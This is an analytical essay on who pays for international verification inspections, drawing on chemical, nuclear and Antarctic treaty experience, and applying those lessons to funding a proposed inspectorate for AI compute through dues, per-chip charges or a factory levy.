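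Governments carried out about 60 inspections in the Antarctic Treaty's first six decades, or roughly one a year. Antarctica has some 70 research stations, and although one inspection usually covers several, some stations have never been inspected. The United States has made the most inspections, more than a dozen, and together with Britain, Australia and New Zealand it probably accounts for over half. Many other countries have taken part only once, often in a joint inspection, or not at all.

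These numbers fit the prediction that making the requester pay leads to too few inspections, with a few rich countries doing them for everybody. But the right number may be low here, because scientists from different countries regularly visit each other's stations and few governments suspect that anyone is hiding weapons there. The choice of stations is a clearer weakness, because a government with a ship in the area tends to inspect the stations it can reach cheaply, which may leave out those that most need checking.

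### Charges for abusive requests

The Chemical Weapons Convention and the nuclear test ban treaty both use the common budget to pay for inspections that one member demands of another, and both allow the requester to be charged only if it abuses the right to demand them. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Executive Council has 12 hours to stop such a "challenge inspection" if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Stopping it requires the votes of three-quarters of the Council, or 31 of 41 members.

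The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 makes inspections harder to get, since at least 30 of its council's 51 members must vote in favour. If the council rejects a request as frivolous or abusive, it can charge the requesting state for the preparations the treaty's staff made. It can also suspend that state's right to request inspections or to sit on the council. The treaty hasn't entered into force, so nobody has used these rules.

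No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention had requested a challenge inspection by the end of 2024, more than 27 years after the convention took effect. Cost can hardly be the reason, because a member that makes an honest request pays nothing beyond its usual contribution. A government that publicly accuses another may have to reveal intelligence, may look foolish if inspectors find nothing, and may face a challenge in return. The Treaty of Tlatelolco made the requester pay for a special inspection, at least at first, and it seems no member ever requested one either. In 1992 its members agreed to leave special inspections to the IAEA.

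Governments therefore rarely request inspections that require an accusation, even when these are free, and charging would discourage the few that might ask. Charging makes more sense for routine extras, such as additional visits to a declared plant, which are easy to request and leave the host bearing much of the cost. Even there, a limit on the number of visits protects the host more reliably than a fee, because a rich rival may be willing to pay.

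## Whether collective funding leads to free-riding and unpaid dues

A common budget works only if members agree to make it large enough and then pay into it. Critics of collective funding expect members to set the budget too low and some to leave their dues unpaid, because a government benefits from inspections whether or not it pays for them.

### Why large members pay more than their share

Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser's *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966) explains who ends up paying for defence in NATO. Each member decides how much to spend, but American forces protect Belgium as well as the United States. The same reasoning applies to a treaty with no common budget, where each state buys as many inspections as it likes.

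Suppose a large state and a small one both worry about a third country's nuclear plant. Each inspection costs €50,000, excluding host costs, and both states see the results.

| Inspection | Value to large state | Value to small state | Total value | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | €120,000 | €60,000 | €180,000 | €50,000 |
| Second | €90,000 | €45,000 | €135,000 | €50,000 |
| Third | €60,000 | €30,000 | €90,000 | €50,000 |
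| Fourth | €36,000 | €18,000 | €54,000 | €50,000 |
| Fifth | €20,000 | €10,000 | €30,000 | €50,000 |

Alone, the small state would buy one inspection. But the large state buys three for its own benefit, and a fourth is worth only €18,000 to the small state, so the small state buys none. The large state pays the whole €150,000 although it gets only two-thirds of the benefit, and the small state gets €135,000 of benefit without paying. Neither state buys the fourth inspection, although it is worth more to the two states together than it costs.

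Olson and Zeckhauser found that larger NATO members tended to spend a bigger share of their national income on defence in 1964. Spending on shared airfields and pipelines did not follow this pattern, because members had agreed to divide those costs by fixed percentages.

Assessed contributions are fixed percentages of the same kind. If the large state owes two-thirds of the budget and the small state one-third, each inspection costs the large state about €33,300 and the small state about €16,700. Both states then want four inspections, which is the right number.

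However, the small state was better off before, when it paid nothing and gained €135,000. It now pays €66,700 for benefits worth €153,000, a gain of €86,300. It also has a reason to default, because if it withholds its share, the agency can afford only two inspections, and the small state loses €48,000 of benefit but saves €66,700. If the large state withholds its share, the agency can afford only one inspection, and the large state loses €186,000 of benefit to save €133,300. On this reasoning, we would expect the members that don't pay to be small ones.

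Many small members do fall behind on their dues. GAO's *Chemical Weapons* (2002) reports that in August 2002, 30 of the OPCW's 147 members owed a total of almost $1 million in assessed contributions, and 16 of those 30 had never paid anything. But these debts had built up over several years and came to less than 2 per cent of one year's budget. Late payment by large members has done far more damage, which the simple theory of free-riding doesn't predict.

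### How shielding worked

Findlay explains that most IAEA members were shielded because their income per head was below a third of the average for the ten richest. For years the agency kept these countries' payments fixed, so the unshielded members paid for nearly all the growth in the safeguards budget.

According to the IAEA's record, India's representative told the Board in June 1989 that the safeguards budget had risen from $1.2 million in 1970 to $51.3 million. A fixed payment that covers 5 per cent of a budget covers only 1 per cent once the budget has grown fivefold. This is roughly how the unshielded members' share rose from a little under 95 per cent in 1976 to almost 99 per cent in 1990.

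At that 1989 meeting, the Board agreed that shielded countries' payments would rise with inflation from 1990 to 1992, at an expected 3.7 per cent a year. The 77 shielded countries were paying only about $650,000 between them, so the first increase would have raised about $24,000. China still complained that its shielding would be "valueless" within a few years. Unshielded members continued to pay for any growth beyond inflation.

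The agency then raised the shielded countries' payments gradually until 2003. In 2006, members agreed to end shielding in stages, starting with the richest group. In 2014, 116 countries were still shielded.

Countries whose payments couldn't rise with the safeguards budget mostly pushed for restraint, although they had an obvious reason to ask for more inspections. In 1989 India viewed the budget's growth with "grave apprehension", and Brazil insisted on no real growth in the agency's budget. Mexico complained that four inspections a year were excessive for a country with one power reactor and two research reactors.

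Their position makes sense if the total budget is fixed, because every extra dollar for safeguards is then a dollar less for technical cooperation. Mexico said it would oppose any increase in safeguards spending at the expense of other activities. So safeguards did cost shielded countries something, though it didn't appear on their bills.

### Budgets that do not grow

Assessed contributions determine how members divide a budget but not how large it should be. When members set the total by consensus, those that want to spend least have the most influence over it.

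*Implementation on a Low Flame* (Kelle 2001) describes a clear example at the OPCW. The secretariat first asked for a 24 per cent budget increase for 2002, then agreed on 4.3 per cent in talks with the Executive Council. Most Council members reportedly supported this, but the United States and Germany objected, and the United States said it could accept 2.8 per cent at most. Members adopted a budget of €61.9 million, which matched the American figure and was a cut after inflation. The final dispute was over about €900,000, of which the United States would have paid around €200,000.

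Large contributors have also resisted spending increases together. The Korea Times describes the Geneva Group, an alliance of major Western contributors that has tried to restrain UN spending since the 1960s. In the 1980s it began to press for "zero real growth", under which budgets rise only with prices. It later pressed for "zero nominal growth", under which budgets stay flat even when prices rise. If prices rise by 3 per cent a year, ten years of zero nominal growth reduce what an agency can buy by about a quarter.

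Switzerland's representative, Mr Baer, criticised the zero-growth policy in the 1989 debate. He said it was a good way to make an organisation more efficient, but unacceptable once it interfered with the agency's legal duties. The amount of nuclear material under safeguards was expected to grow by 39 per cent between 1989 and 1994, while the secretariat planned to increase the safeguards budget by 23 per cent between 1990 and 1995. Even if members had approved the whole increase, the agency would have had roughly a tenth less to spend per kilogram of material.

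According to Findlay, decades of tight budgets left the IAEA with laboratories that broke its own safety and security recommendations. The agency spent about 0.6 per cent of its budget on training, compared with about 1 per cent at many other UN bodies. However, he accepts that the pressure probably made the agency leaner, and UN auditors thought so too. A flat budget could mean that members are free-riding or that they have found some waste.

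Voluntary contributions are better evidence that the regular budget is too small, because some governments pay extra for work it doesn't cover. For 2016 the IAEA expected €7.6 million in voluntary contributions for safeguards, which still left €13.5 million of planned safeguards work unfunded. The donors were the European Commission and ten countries, nearly all of them rich. This is close to what Olson and Zeckhauser would predict, with a few members that have a strong interest paying for the extra work and everyone else benefiting.

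Voluntary contributions are also a poor substitute for dues because they can stop from one year to the next. The IAEA can offer only one-year contracts to staff it pays with this money, and Findlay reports that many leading experts have turned these contracts down.

### The IAEA's cash crisis in 2026

The IAEA used to collect most of its dues within the year, collecting almost 93 per cent in 2013. But in May 2026 the EU (2026) expressed concern about an "unprecedented" rise in unpaid contributions. Members owed €124.2 million, equal to nearly a third of the total assessment for 2025.

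The EU's *Financial situation of the IAEA* (2026) reports that the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, told the Board in June that the agency could cover its operations only until mid-August. More than half of the members hadn't yet paid for 2026, including some of the largest contributors. The crisis continued into September, when The Korea Times blamed the United States and China in particular. Together they owe 45 per cent of the annual budget, roughly $250 million, and both had increasingly failed to pay on time.

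American payments were late long before this. Contributions are due on 1 January, but the United States doesn't pay until its next fiscal year begins on 1 October. Findlay traces the delay to 1981, when President Ronald Reagan's administration wanted a one-time saving in the federal budget. Congress would have to pay two years' contributions in one year to return to the old timetable.

The IAEA can just about manage if one payer this large is late. If all the others paid on 1 January, their three-quarters of the budget would last until about 1 October, when the American money was due. But if China's fifth is late as well, the remaining 55 per cent runs out around 20 July. The agency's reserve when Findlay wrote, worth two weeks of spending, would extend that to early August. This is close to Grossi's date, but partly by luck, since the estimate assumes that all other members had paid and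 many smaller ones hadn't.

In the two-state example, the large state would lose by refusing to pay, but it may not lose by paying late, because most inspections can still go ahead if the agency uses its reserve and postpones other spending. At 4 per cent interest, a government that delays a €110 million contribution by nine months gains about €3.3 million. Governments can also pay late to apply pressure. John Carlson and John Tilemann call the delays "bullying behaviour" in their Korea Times article.

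In October 2026, *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies* (Stricker 2026) noted that the United States was reportedly limiting funding to two leading nonproliferation agencies, even though the State Department had identified both as directly serving American security. This makes it hard to argue that the United States pays late because it sees no value in verification.

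The IAEA's only penalty for late payment is to suspend the vote of a member more than two years in arrears. A government can therefore pay several months late every year at no risk. At the OPCW, a similar rule has mostly punished countries that owe very little. Kelle reports that in April 2001, 31 members had lost their votes over debts totalling about €660,000. The United States, Germany and Italy together owed €9.9 million for that year, but they kept their votes because they were only a few months late.

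The United States and China owe 42 per cent of the UN's regular budget, according to GZERO Media's *The UN’s “major donor syndrome”* (2026), so any inspectorate that uses the UN scale will also depend heavily on those two governments. Charging the inspected party might avoid this problem, but only if the inspected states paid more reliably.

### Bargaining over inspectors' salaries

The possessor-pays rule also gives governments a way to pass costs to others. If the OPCW doesn't charge a possessor for part of an inspection, the common budget has to cover it. The United States had a 22 per cent share of the common budget, so it would save 78 cents for every dollar it removed from its own inspection bill. Russia had a much smaller share, so it would save nearly the whole dollar.

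Both countries tried to keep their bills down. *From Paper to Reality* (Kelle 2007) describes a dispute over inspectors' salaries that ran through the OPCW's first three annual conferences. Members reached a provisional compromise in May 1997, when Russia was absent. They agreed on new wording in December, but it was so loose that other members feared Russia would pay only operating costs and no salaries. The Soviet Union's earlier proposal for sharing administrative costs had included staff costs.

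In November 1998 the OPCW settled the matter by dividing yearly pay by 365, which in the earlier example left the common budget to cover about 40 per cent of the cost of each working day. Some members thought the possessors were close to violating the convention. Kelle rightly considers the sums "almost negligible" beside the cost of destroying the weapons, but the OPCW had much less money than the governments it was billing.

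### Where the reimbursements went

From 1997 to mid-2002, the OPCW collected only about half of the reimbursements it had budgeted for, according to GAO figures.

| Running total | Budgeted | Invoiced | Collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 1998 | 8.2 | 5.9 | 0.2 |
| End of 1999 | 14.8 | 9.2 | 4.4 |
| End of 2000 | 19.9 | 12.6 | 8.9 |
| End of 2001 | 23.5 | 15.1 | 12.1 |
| June 2002 | 26.1 | 15.5 | 13.5 |

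The last row somewhat overstates the gap because it includes the whole budget for 2002 but invoices only up to February. Even so, the OPCW had never billed most of the missing money. Up to the end of 2001, it invoiced only 64 per cent of what it had budgeted. By June 2002, possessors had paid 87 per cent of all the invoices.

The main reason was that possessors had been too optimistic in their destruction plans. The OPCW used these plans to forecast its inspections, but new destruction plants opened late or ran into problems. The US State Department told GAO that the plans had overstated activity by 30 per cent or more, which would account for most of the unbilled money. When an inspection doesn't happen, the OPCW saves the cost of flights and hotels but still pays the inspectors' salaries.

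Possessors also paid late, as the first row of the table shows. The United States and Russia often took several years to pay because they had trouble finding the money in their budgets. In 2001, according to Kelle, they owed more than 80 per cent of the unpaid reimbursements. But China, France, Iran, Japan, South Korea and Britain had paid in full, so the rule could work when a government was willing to pay.

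The OPCW caused some of the delay. It often sent invoices late, and some contained mistakes, so possessors withheld payment until it corrected them. The OPCW also had to pay for each inspection before it could bill for it, so even immediate payment of a correct invoice would have come too late to help much.

Staff costs added to the OPCW's deficit, but they had nothing to do with who paid for inspections. The OPCW had upgraded many jobs in 1999, and UN pay rises increased the cost further. Its 2002 budget underestimated staff costs by $1.8 million, about a third of the $5.2 million deficit the OPCW expected that year.

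Together, these problems led the OPCW to carry out only 200 of the 293 inspections it had planned for 2001. It completed 78 per cent of its planned inspections at weapons-related sites, but only 57 per cent of those at industry sites. When money was short, the OPCW cut industry inspections first because nobody reimbursed it for them. A possessor's late payment could therefore reduce inspections of chemical plants in other countries.

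The OPCW later cut its forecasts of reimbursement income by 30 per cent, and the United States considered paying inspectors' salaries in advance. A treaty could go further and charge each possessor an estimated sum at the start of the year, then correct it at the end. This would solve the timing problem, but a government that struggled to pay afterwards might struggle just as much to pay in advance.

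Collective funding is more predictable in one respect, because each member's bill is fixed before the year begins. Under the possessor-pays rule, the OPCW knew neither how much it would be owed nor when it would be paid. The IAEA's crisis shows that a fixed bill helps little if two governments owe almost half of the total and pay late. But the OPCW's reimbursements also depended mainly on two governments, so charging the inspected party didn't spread the risk more widely.

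### Making a state pay for its inspections

A treaty inspectorate usually can't stop inspecting a member that doesn't pay, as a private company could, without harming the other members that rely on its findings. A government with something to hide might even welcome a break in inspections. If the OPCW had refused to inspect Russia's chemical weapons until Russia paid, the other members would have lost the inspectors' findings on the largest stockpile in the world.

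Stopping inspections would put more pressure on a country that needs them for trade. A nuclear company that couldn't import fuel without safeguards would have a strong reason to pay quickly. But the IAEA's legal duty to inspect would make this threat hard to carry out.

Loss of voting rights didn't put much pressure on possessors either. By April 2001 Russia had paid none of the reimbursements it owed, yet it kept its vote, because the 31 members without one were all behind on their assessed contributions. A treaty could close this gap by treating unpaid inspection bills like unpaid dues. It could also charge interest under either payment rule. Interest at 4 per cent would cancel the €3.3 million a government gains by paying a €110 million contribution nine months late, though it wouldn't stop a government that was withholding the money to apply pressure.

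### When there is less or more to inspect

Income from charges falls as there is less to inspect. The OPCW budgeted $6.6 million in reimbursements for 1999 but expects only about €248,000 for 2026, because the United States destroyed the last of the declared stockpiles in 2023. Most of the fall reflects successful disarmament, and the OPCW no longer needs as many inspectors at weapons sites. But it still needs laboratories and trained staff in case someone finds more weapons, as happened in Syria. If it had relied on charges to cover these fixed costs, it would no longer have enough money for them. Under collective funding, members can keep paying for them after all declared weapons have been destroyed.

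The IAEA has had the opposite problem, with its work growing faster than its budget. If inspected states had paid for each visit, its income would have risen whenever a new plant opened, without members having to negotiate an increase. But the effect would have been modest if the fees covered only the added cost of each visit. If such fees had supplied a fifth of the safeguards budget in 1989, roughly the same share as at the OPCW, and inspections had then grown by 39 per cent, in line with the expected growth in nuclear material, safeguards income would have risen by about 8 per cent. Members would still have had to negotiate most of the 23 per cent increase that the secretariat wanted.

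## Applying the arguments to AI, where a few states host most frontier compute

Most of the world's AI chips are in the United States, so if an agreement charged states for the computing power on their territory, the US government would pay most of the total. No international body inspects AI data centres yet, so predictions about how governments would react to such charges are inferences from other treaties and from domestic regulation.

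### Where the chips are

Frontier compute means the concentrations of advanced chips on which companies train and run the most capable AI models. Nobody publishes a reliable count of it by country, but the research group Epoch AI has estimated where all AI compute is, not only frontier compute. It estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that 72 per cent of the AI compute acquired since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China makes itself.

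The estimate relies on customs records, which are useful because almost all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging (何 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report). The American share of new compute rose to 78 per cent in the first half of 2026. China has about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips by number, but many of them are less powerful.

China's share is harder to measure. An older Epoch AI count of chip clusters, from May 2025, gave China 15 per cent and the United States about three-quarters. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats such counts of Chinese clusters as lower bounds because little information about them is public. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. In Epoch AI's middle estimate, smugglers had brought chips equivalent to 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

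Some of this compute is in very large sites that would be easy to find. Liang (2026) reports in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* that more than 60 such sites were running or under construction in July 2026, three of them in China. They account for about 27 per cent of the world's AI compute. The rest is spread over many smaller sites, and according to Epoch AI, most of the world's AI compute probably doesn't go to the leading developers.

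### What the draft agreements provide

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American organisation that wants governments to stop companies from building AI far more capable than people. Its staff wrote the most detailed draft agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would ban the largest training runs, monitor medium-sized ones and put nearly all AI chips under inspection.

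Only Executive Council members would pay for the coalition's regular budget, so every other coalition member would get the inspections free. At first the council would consist of the United States and China, which would agree on each other's shares and adopt the budget by consensus. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), a shorter version published in May 2026, presents the draft as one example of what governments could sign.

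*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published with the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has many of the same technical rules but a different funding system. All members would contribute on a scale based on the UN's, with a floor and a ceiling. They could also contribute voluntarily to AI safety research and assistance for other members, but not to inspections.

Both drafts therefore use collective funding, though only two parties pay in the first. Neither funding clause sets the size of the budget, charges a state for its own inspections or mentions host costs. Scher and colleagues do note in their commentary that the US government might have to compensate chip owners if it seized chips to move them to monitored sites. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) observe in *Verification for International AI Governance* that an AI agreement's political feasibility can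 depend on whether states can verify it, so the missing budget figure is a serious gap.

Two of the precedents that Scher and colleagues cite for keeping inspectors permanently at private sites use different payment rules. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations two inspectors at each American nuclear power plant and recovers most of its budget from the companies it regulates. The US Department of Agriculture keeps inspectors in slaughterhouses. Taxpayers fund their normal shifts, and the companies pay for overtime.

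### Splitting a $300 million budget

Suppose an AI inspectorate spends $300 million a year, which is more than the IAEA and the OPCW together budgeted for verification in 2026. The United States pays 22 per cent of the UN's regular budget and China pays 20 per cent. The table uses those rates and Epoch AI's shares of compute, and adds two invented states. One is a mid-sized host that pays 1 per cent of the UN budget and has 3 per cent of the world's compute, and the other pays 0.1 per cent and has no frontier compute.

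| State | By UN scale | By hosted compute | Half by each |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $66 million | $216 million | $141 million |
| China | $60 million | $30 million | $45 million |
| Mid-sized host | $3 million | $9 million | $6 million |
| State with no frontier compute | $300,000 | $0 | $150,000 |

Charging by hosted compute would more than triple the American bill and halve the Chinese one. Rich countries with little compute would also pay less. Japan, with a UN rate of about 7 per cent, would owe about $21 million on the UN scale and much less by compute. Most governments would therefore pay less under a compute-based charge, while the United States and a few smaller hosts would pay more.

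The method of counting matters most for China. It would owe $30 million if charged by computing power, $45 million by the 2025 count of clusters and $54 million by number of chips. It would owe $60 million on the UN scale, so it would prefer any of these compute-based charges, but it would have a reason to argue for computing power as the measure. Shares will also change, and Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that by 2031 China will have around 15 per cent of the world's compute and Europe around 5 per cent.

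Under MIRI's draft, the two council members would have to cover the whole $300 million. If they divided it in proportion to their UN rates, the United States would pay $157 million and China $143 million. If they divided it in proportion to compute, the United States would pay $263 million and China $37 million. China could refuse the split by UN rates and the United States could refuse the split by compute, and without consensus there would be no budget.

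### Whether a fee could deter a large host

World spending on AI data centres and equipment is approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI. The inspectorate's $300 million budget would be about 0.03 per cent of that.

The charge per chip would be just as small. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world's AI compute at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, each matching the speed of one H100 chip. An equal split of $300 million a year would come to about $17.50 per H100-equivalent. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, or $31,000 each, so the owner would pay less than 0.06 per cent of a chip's price each year. Newer chips deliver the same speed for less money, which would raise that percentage, but the charge would also be spread over more compute. Liang's figures imply about 44 million H100-equivalents worldwide in mid-2026, which would lower the charge to about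 $7.

The $300 million figure could be far too low. Scher and colleagues want continuous checks at every cluster of chips above 16 H100-equivalents, at first with inspectors who have physical access. Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes about five employees. Keeping two on duty at each of 1,000 sites would therefore take 10,000 employees, who would cost $1.5 billion a year at $150,000 each. That would still be only 0.15 per cent of what companies spend on AI infrastructure.

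Host costs could be much larger than the fees. At $17.50 a year per H100-equivalent, a data centre with 100,000 of them would owe $1.75 million a year. Its chips would have cost about $3.1 billion at 2025 prices. If the chips last four years, switching them all off for one day would waste $2.1 million, more than the annual fee. Under MIRI's draft, owners would have to switch chips off whenever the inspectorate judged that it couldn't verify their use, and the inspectorate could also limit how fast chips run or communicate with each other.

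Under its rule on extraordinary expenses, the IAEA pays for some costly requests it has agreed to in advance. That rule would be hard to copy on this scale. If an AI inspectorate compensated owners for every stoppage, its entire $300 million would cover about 140 idle days at one such data centre. Who pays for stoppages therefore matters more financially than who pays the inspectors, and the draft's funding clause does not settle it.

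### Who creates the risk

The state that has chemical weapons usually also controls them, but an AI model can involve several countries. Suppose an American company owns a data centre in Malaysia with 100,000 H100-equivalents. It rents 60 per cent of the capacity to a Chinese developer and the rest to European companies. The yearly inspection charge is $1.75 million. If the host pays, Malaysia owes all of it, and if the owner's home country pays, the United States does. If the users' home countries pay in proportion to use, China owes $1.05 million and European countries owe $700,000.

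Most frontier developers don't own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that a cluster's location doesn't determine who uses it, because customers can rent many clusters remotely. Ownership is even more concentrated than location. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If owners paid in proportion to their compute, those five would pay $213 million of the $300 million.

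Liu and Turobov (2026), in their *AI supply chain country report*, divide the supply chain into 137 elements and separate what happens on a country's territory from what its companies do elsewhere. Swiss companies are linked to nine elements, but only one takes place in Switzerland. Vietnam has four on its territory and one linked to its companies. Liu and Turobov add that neither kind of link proves that the government has control. A charge on the host state could therefore fall on a government with little control over how the chips are used.

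American export rules depend on who owns and uses the chips, as well as which state hosts them. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, guidance from May 2026 requires a licence to export advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the chips go to a third country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made some chip sales to China easier in January. But exporters must list the customers in China and several other countries who will use the chips remotely, as ArentFox Schiff explains in *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*.

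Congress may go further. According to *BIS Export Policy Shift*, by the data-centre contractor Introl, the House of Representatives has passed a Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22. The Act is meant to stop customers from getting round the export controls by renting chips through the cloud. Officials and legislators in Washington evidently think the danger depends on who uses the chips.

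If a treaty adopted that view, risk-creator-pays would mean charging the user's country. The American rules are a poor model because they single out China and a few other countries, whereas a treaty would have to apply the same rule to an American developer renting chips in Malaysia. To work out the bills, the inspectorate would need to know every customer of every data centre. Companies regard their customer lists as secret, so disclosing them could cost the companies more than the charge itself.

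Pigou's reasoning suggests charging whoever can reduce the danger most cheaply, but several parties can reduce the danger from AI. The developer decides what to train, the chip owner decides who may rent the chips and what records to keep, and the host government can enforce the rules and let inspectors in. Coase's objection is strongest here because none of them creates the risk alone.

The companies may not care much who gets the bill. An owner that paid $17.50 a year per H100-equivalent could recover the charge by adding a fifth of a cent to the hourly rent. Billing the host government, which could then collect from owners, would be simplest because that government signs the treaty and admits the inspectors. This argument rests on convenience and doesn't show that hosts are to blame for the danger.

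Charging for compute also treats all chips alike, although a hundred thousand chips answering questions with an existing model pose less danger than the same chips training a more capable one. A country that mainly runs old models would pay for what its equipment could do, like a country with a large civilian nuclear industry and no wish for a bomb. Any such charge would miss some of the danger, because developers have already published many models that anyone can download and run on too few chips to need inspection.

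### Joining by large and small hosts

The American bill of $216 million would be small next to what joining could cost American companies. MIRI's draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, which is less than developers used for several leading models in 2025. Scher and colleagues accept that their plan "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI" and could leak sensitive information. A government's decision to join would therefore depend on whether it accepted these drawbacks, and hardly at all on the fee. An agreement that only monitored training would cost companies less, but inspectors would still see valuable code and data.

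Experience with the Chemical Weapons Convention supports this inference. Russia joined before it knew what its inspections would cost, and the US Senate put much of its effort into protecting company secrets. But the Senate also capped the yearly American contribution to the OPCW's common budget at $25 million, and $216 million is nearly nine times that, before adjusting for inflation. Although $216 million is only 0.03 per cent of AI spending, legislators may well notice it in the federal budget, particularly if China pays $30 million. This is a reason to collect the money from companies.

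A mid-sized host with 3 per cent of the world's compute has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, worth about $16 billion at 2025 prices. Charging by compute instead of by the UN scale would raise its bill by $6 million. Under both drafts, only members could own large clusters of AI chips, and MIRI's version adds a general refusal to sell chips to non-members. Since chips last only a few years, a host outside the agreement would soon have few working ones. Access to chips would therefore probably matter more to the host than the fee, just as access to nuclear fuel does for a country that needs to import it.

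Fees could matter more when a company chooses between host countries. American banks can easily change supervisors and respond somewhat to differences in fees, and companies may be able to switch between data centre sites just as easily. If every member state has the same charge per unit of compute, a company can't reduce the charge by moving from one to another. A flat fee per country would influence the choice more, because a new host would have to pay the whole fee for its first data centre.

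States with no frontier compute might object to paying at all, as developing countries did when negotiators proposed sharing the cost of verifying chemical weapons destruction. Their membership matters because companies could build data centres in states that don't join. On the UN scale, however, a country at the minimum rate would pay only $3,000 a year. MIRI's draft avoids the problem by charging these states nothing.

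### Declaring clusters and training runs

Under MIRI's draft, each member would have 120 days to register every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents and would update the register at least every 90 days. Scher and colleagues think sites with 100,000 chips are easy to find and sites with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and think clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. The table compares two ways of charging for these clusters, using 2025 chip prices.

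| Size of cluster | Ease of finding it | $50,000 visit, as share of chip cost | Yearly charge at $17.50 per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Quite difficult | 8% | $350 |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 0.16% | $17,500 |
| 10,000 | Probably easy | 0.016% | $175,000 |
| 100,000 | Easy | 0.0016% | $1.75 million |

A fee for each visit would be heaviest, relative to the value of the chips, for the clusters that are easiest to hide. The earlier model of declarations implies that such a fee would do real harm, because fees matter most for minor sites with a low chance of discovery. A university with 20 chips could also split them between two buildings to stay below the threshold. The draft forbids this, but inspectors would struggle to detect it. A charge per chip largely avoids the problem, since few owners would risk a penalty to save $350.

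Charging for each declared training run would be even riskier. The draft requires developers to report runs above 10²² operations, which 16 H100s can complete in about a week. If each chip rents for $2 an hour, such a run costs about $5,400. A $50,000 review fee would be more than nine times the cost of the training, and a developer could avoid it by stopping just below the threshold or not reporting the run. For a run at the upper limit, which is a hundred times larger, the fee would add about 9 per cent to the cost. A common budget should therefore pay for reviewing these runs, or the fee should rise with the amount of computation.

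Fees would matter less for illegally held chips. If China had to declare 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, the charge would be about $11.6 million a year. But declaring them could expose the companies that bought them and the routes they used, and the United States might respond with new sanctions. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner 2026) cites another estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025 alone. A promise not to punish past smuggling would probably do more than free inspections to make China's declaration complete. Syria's declaration was incomplete even though it paid no fee, which also suggests that waiving fees is not enough to secure a full declaration.

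### A levy on chip sales

Members could instead charge manufacturers a fee on chips leaving the factory. Hiding a data centre would then not avoid the fee, because the manufacturer would have paid it before the chips arrived. The idea resembles Shea's proposed surcharge on nuclear electricity.

A levy would be fairly easy to collect because so few companies are involved. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes almost all the leading AI chips, according to Stanford HAI. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* covers five designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) that together account for the large majority of the world's AI compute. MIRI's draft would already have inspectors track every new AI chip from the factory to a declared site, so they would have the numbers needed to calculate the levy.

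The levy could be very low. World compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, so about 12 million of the 17.1 million H100-equivalents in Stanford HAI's count were less than a year old. Charging $25 for each of these would raise $300 million, and $25 is 0.08 per cent of the 2025 price of an H100. The levy should be based on computing speed rather than price, because Google and Amazon design chips largely for their own data centres and may never sell them.

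Some of this trade already carries a much larger charge. The January 2026 American rule came with a 25 per cent tariff on the chips it allowed companies to sell to China, according to Introl. The tariff has other purposes and its revenue goes to the US government, so it is a precedent for collecting a charge on chips but not for giving the proceeds to an international body.

Collecting the levy at the factory would work better than collecting it at the border. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. A levy based on Malaysia's export records would have missed the difference.

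The levy also has gaps. It would raise nothing from chips already in use. Chinese factories could make chips without paying it unless inspectors had access to those factories too, although Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Taiwan is not a UN member, and China might object to an arrangement that treated it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest following the example of nuclear safeguards, which Taiwan accepts through an agreement with the United States and the IAEA.

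Income would also fall if the agreement slowed the industry. MIRI's draft allows the council to limit chip production. If the world's stock stayed at 17.1 million H100-equivalents and owners replaced a quarter of them each year, the levy would have to rise from $25 to $70 to bring in the same amount, which is still only about 0.2 per cent of the price. The OPCW's income from possessors shrank similarly as they destroyed their weapons, but the AI inspectorate would still have to monitor all the remaining chips. It would therefore need a levy that members could increase quickly.

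Buyers would bear most of the cost, and most of them are American, so the final distribution would be similar to the one for hosted compute, with about 72 per cent coming from the United States. But Congress would not have to vote on a $216 million payment each year, and no host would have a financial reason to leave a cluster off its register.

### Inspections voted by states that host nothing

The treaty draft published with the book gives each member one vote in the conference that adopts the budget. A council of five permanent and ten elected members could approve a challenge inspection by majority vote. If all 15 voted, eight members could send inspectors to an American data centre, even if none of the eight had a data centre of its own.

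Suppose an inspection costs the agency $50,000 and stops a data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents for one day. The full cost, including the lost computing time, is about $2.2 million. A state that contributes 0.1 per cent of the agency's budget pays only $50 of this. Such a state has a small *s* and a *q* of zero in the earlier voting condition, so it will support any inspection that it values at more than $50. Overinspection therefore looks like a greater danger for AI than for chemicals, where inspecting a factory rarely stops production.

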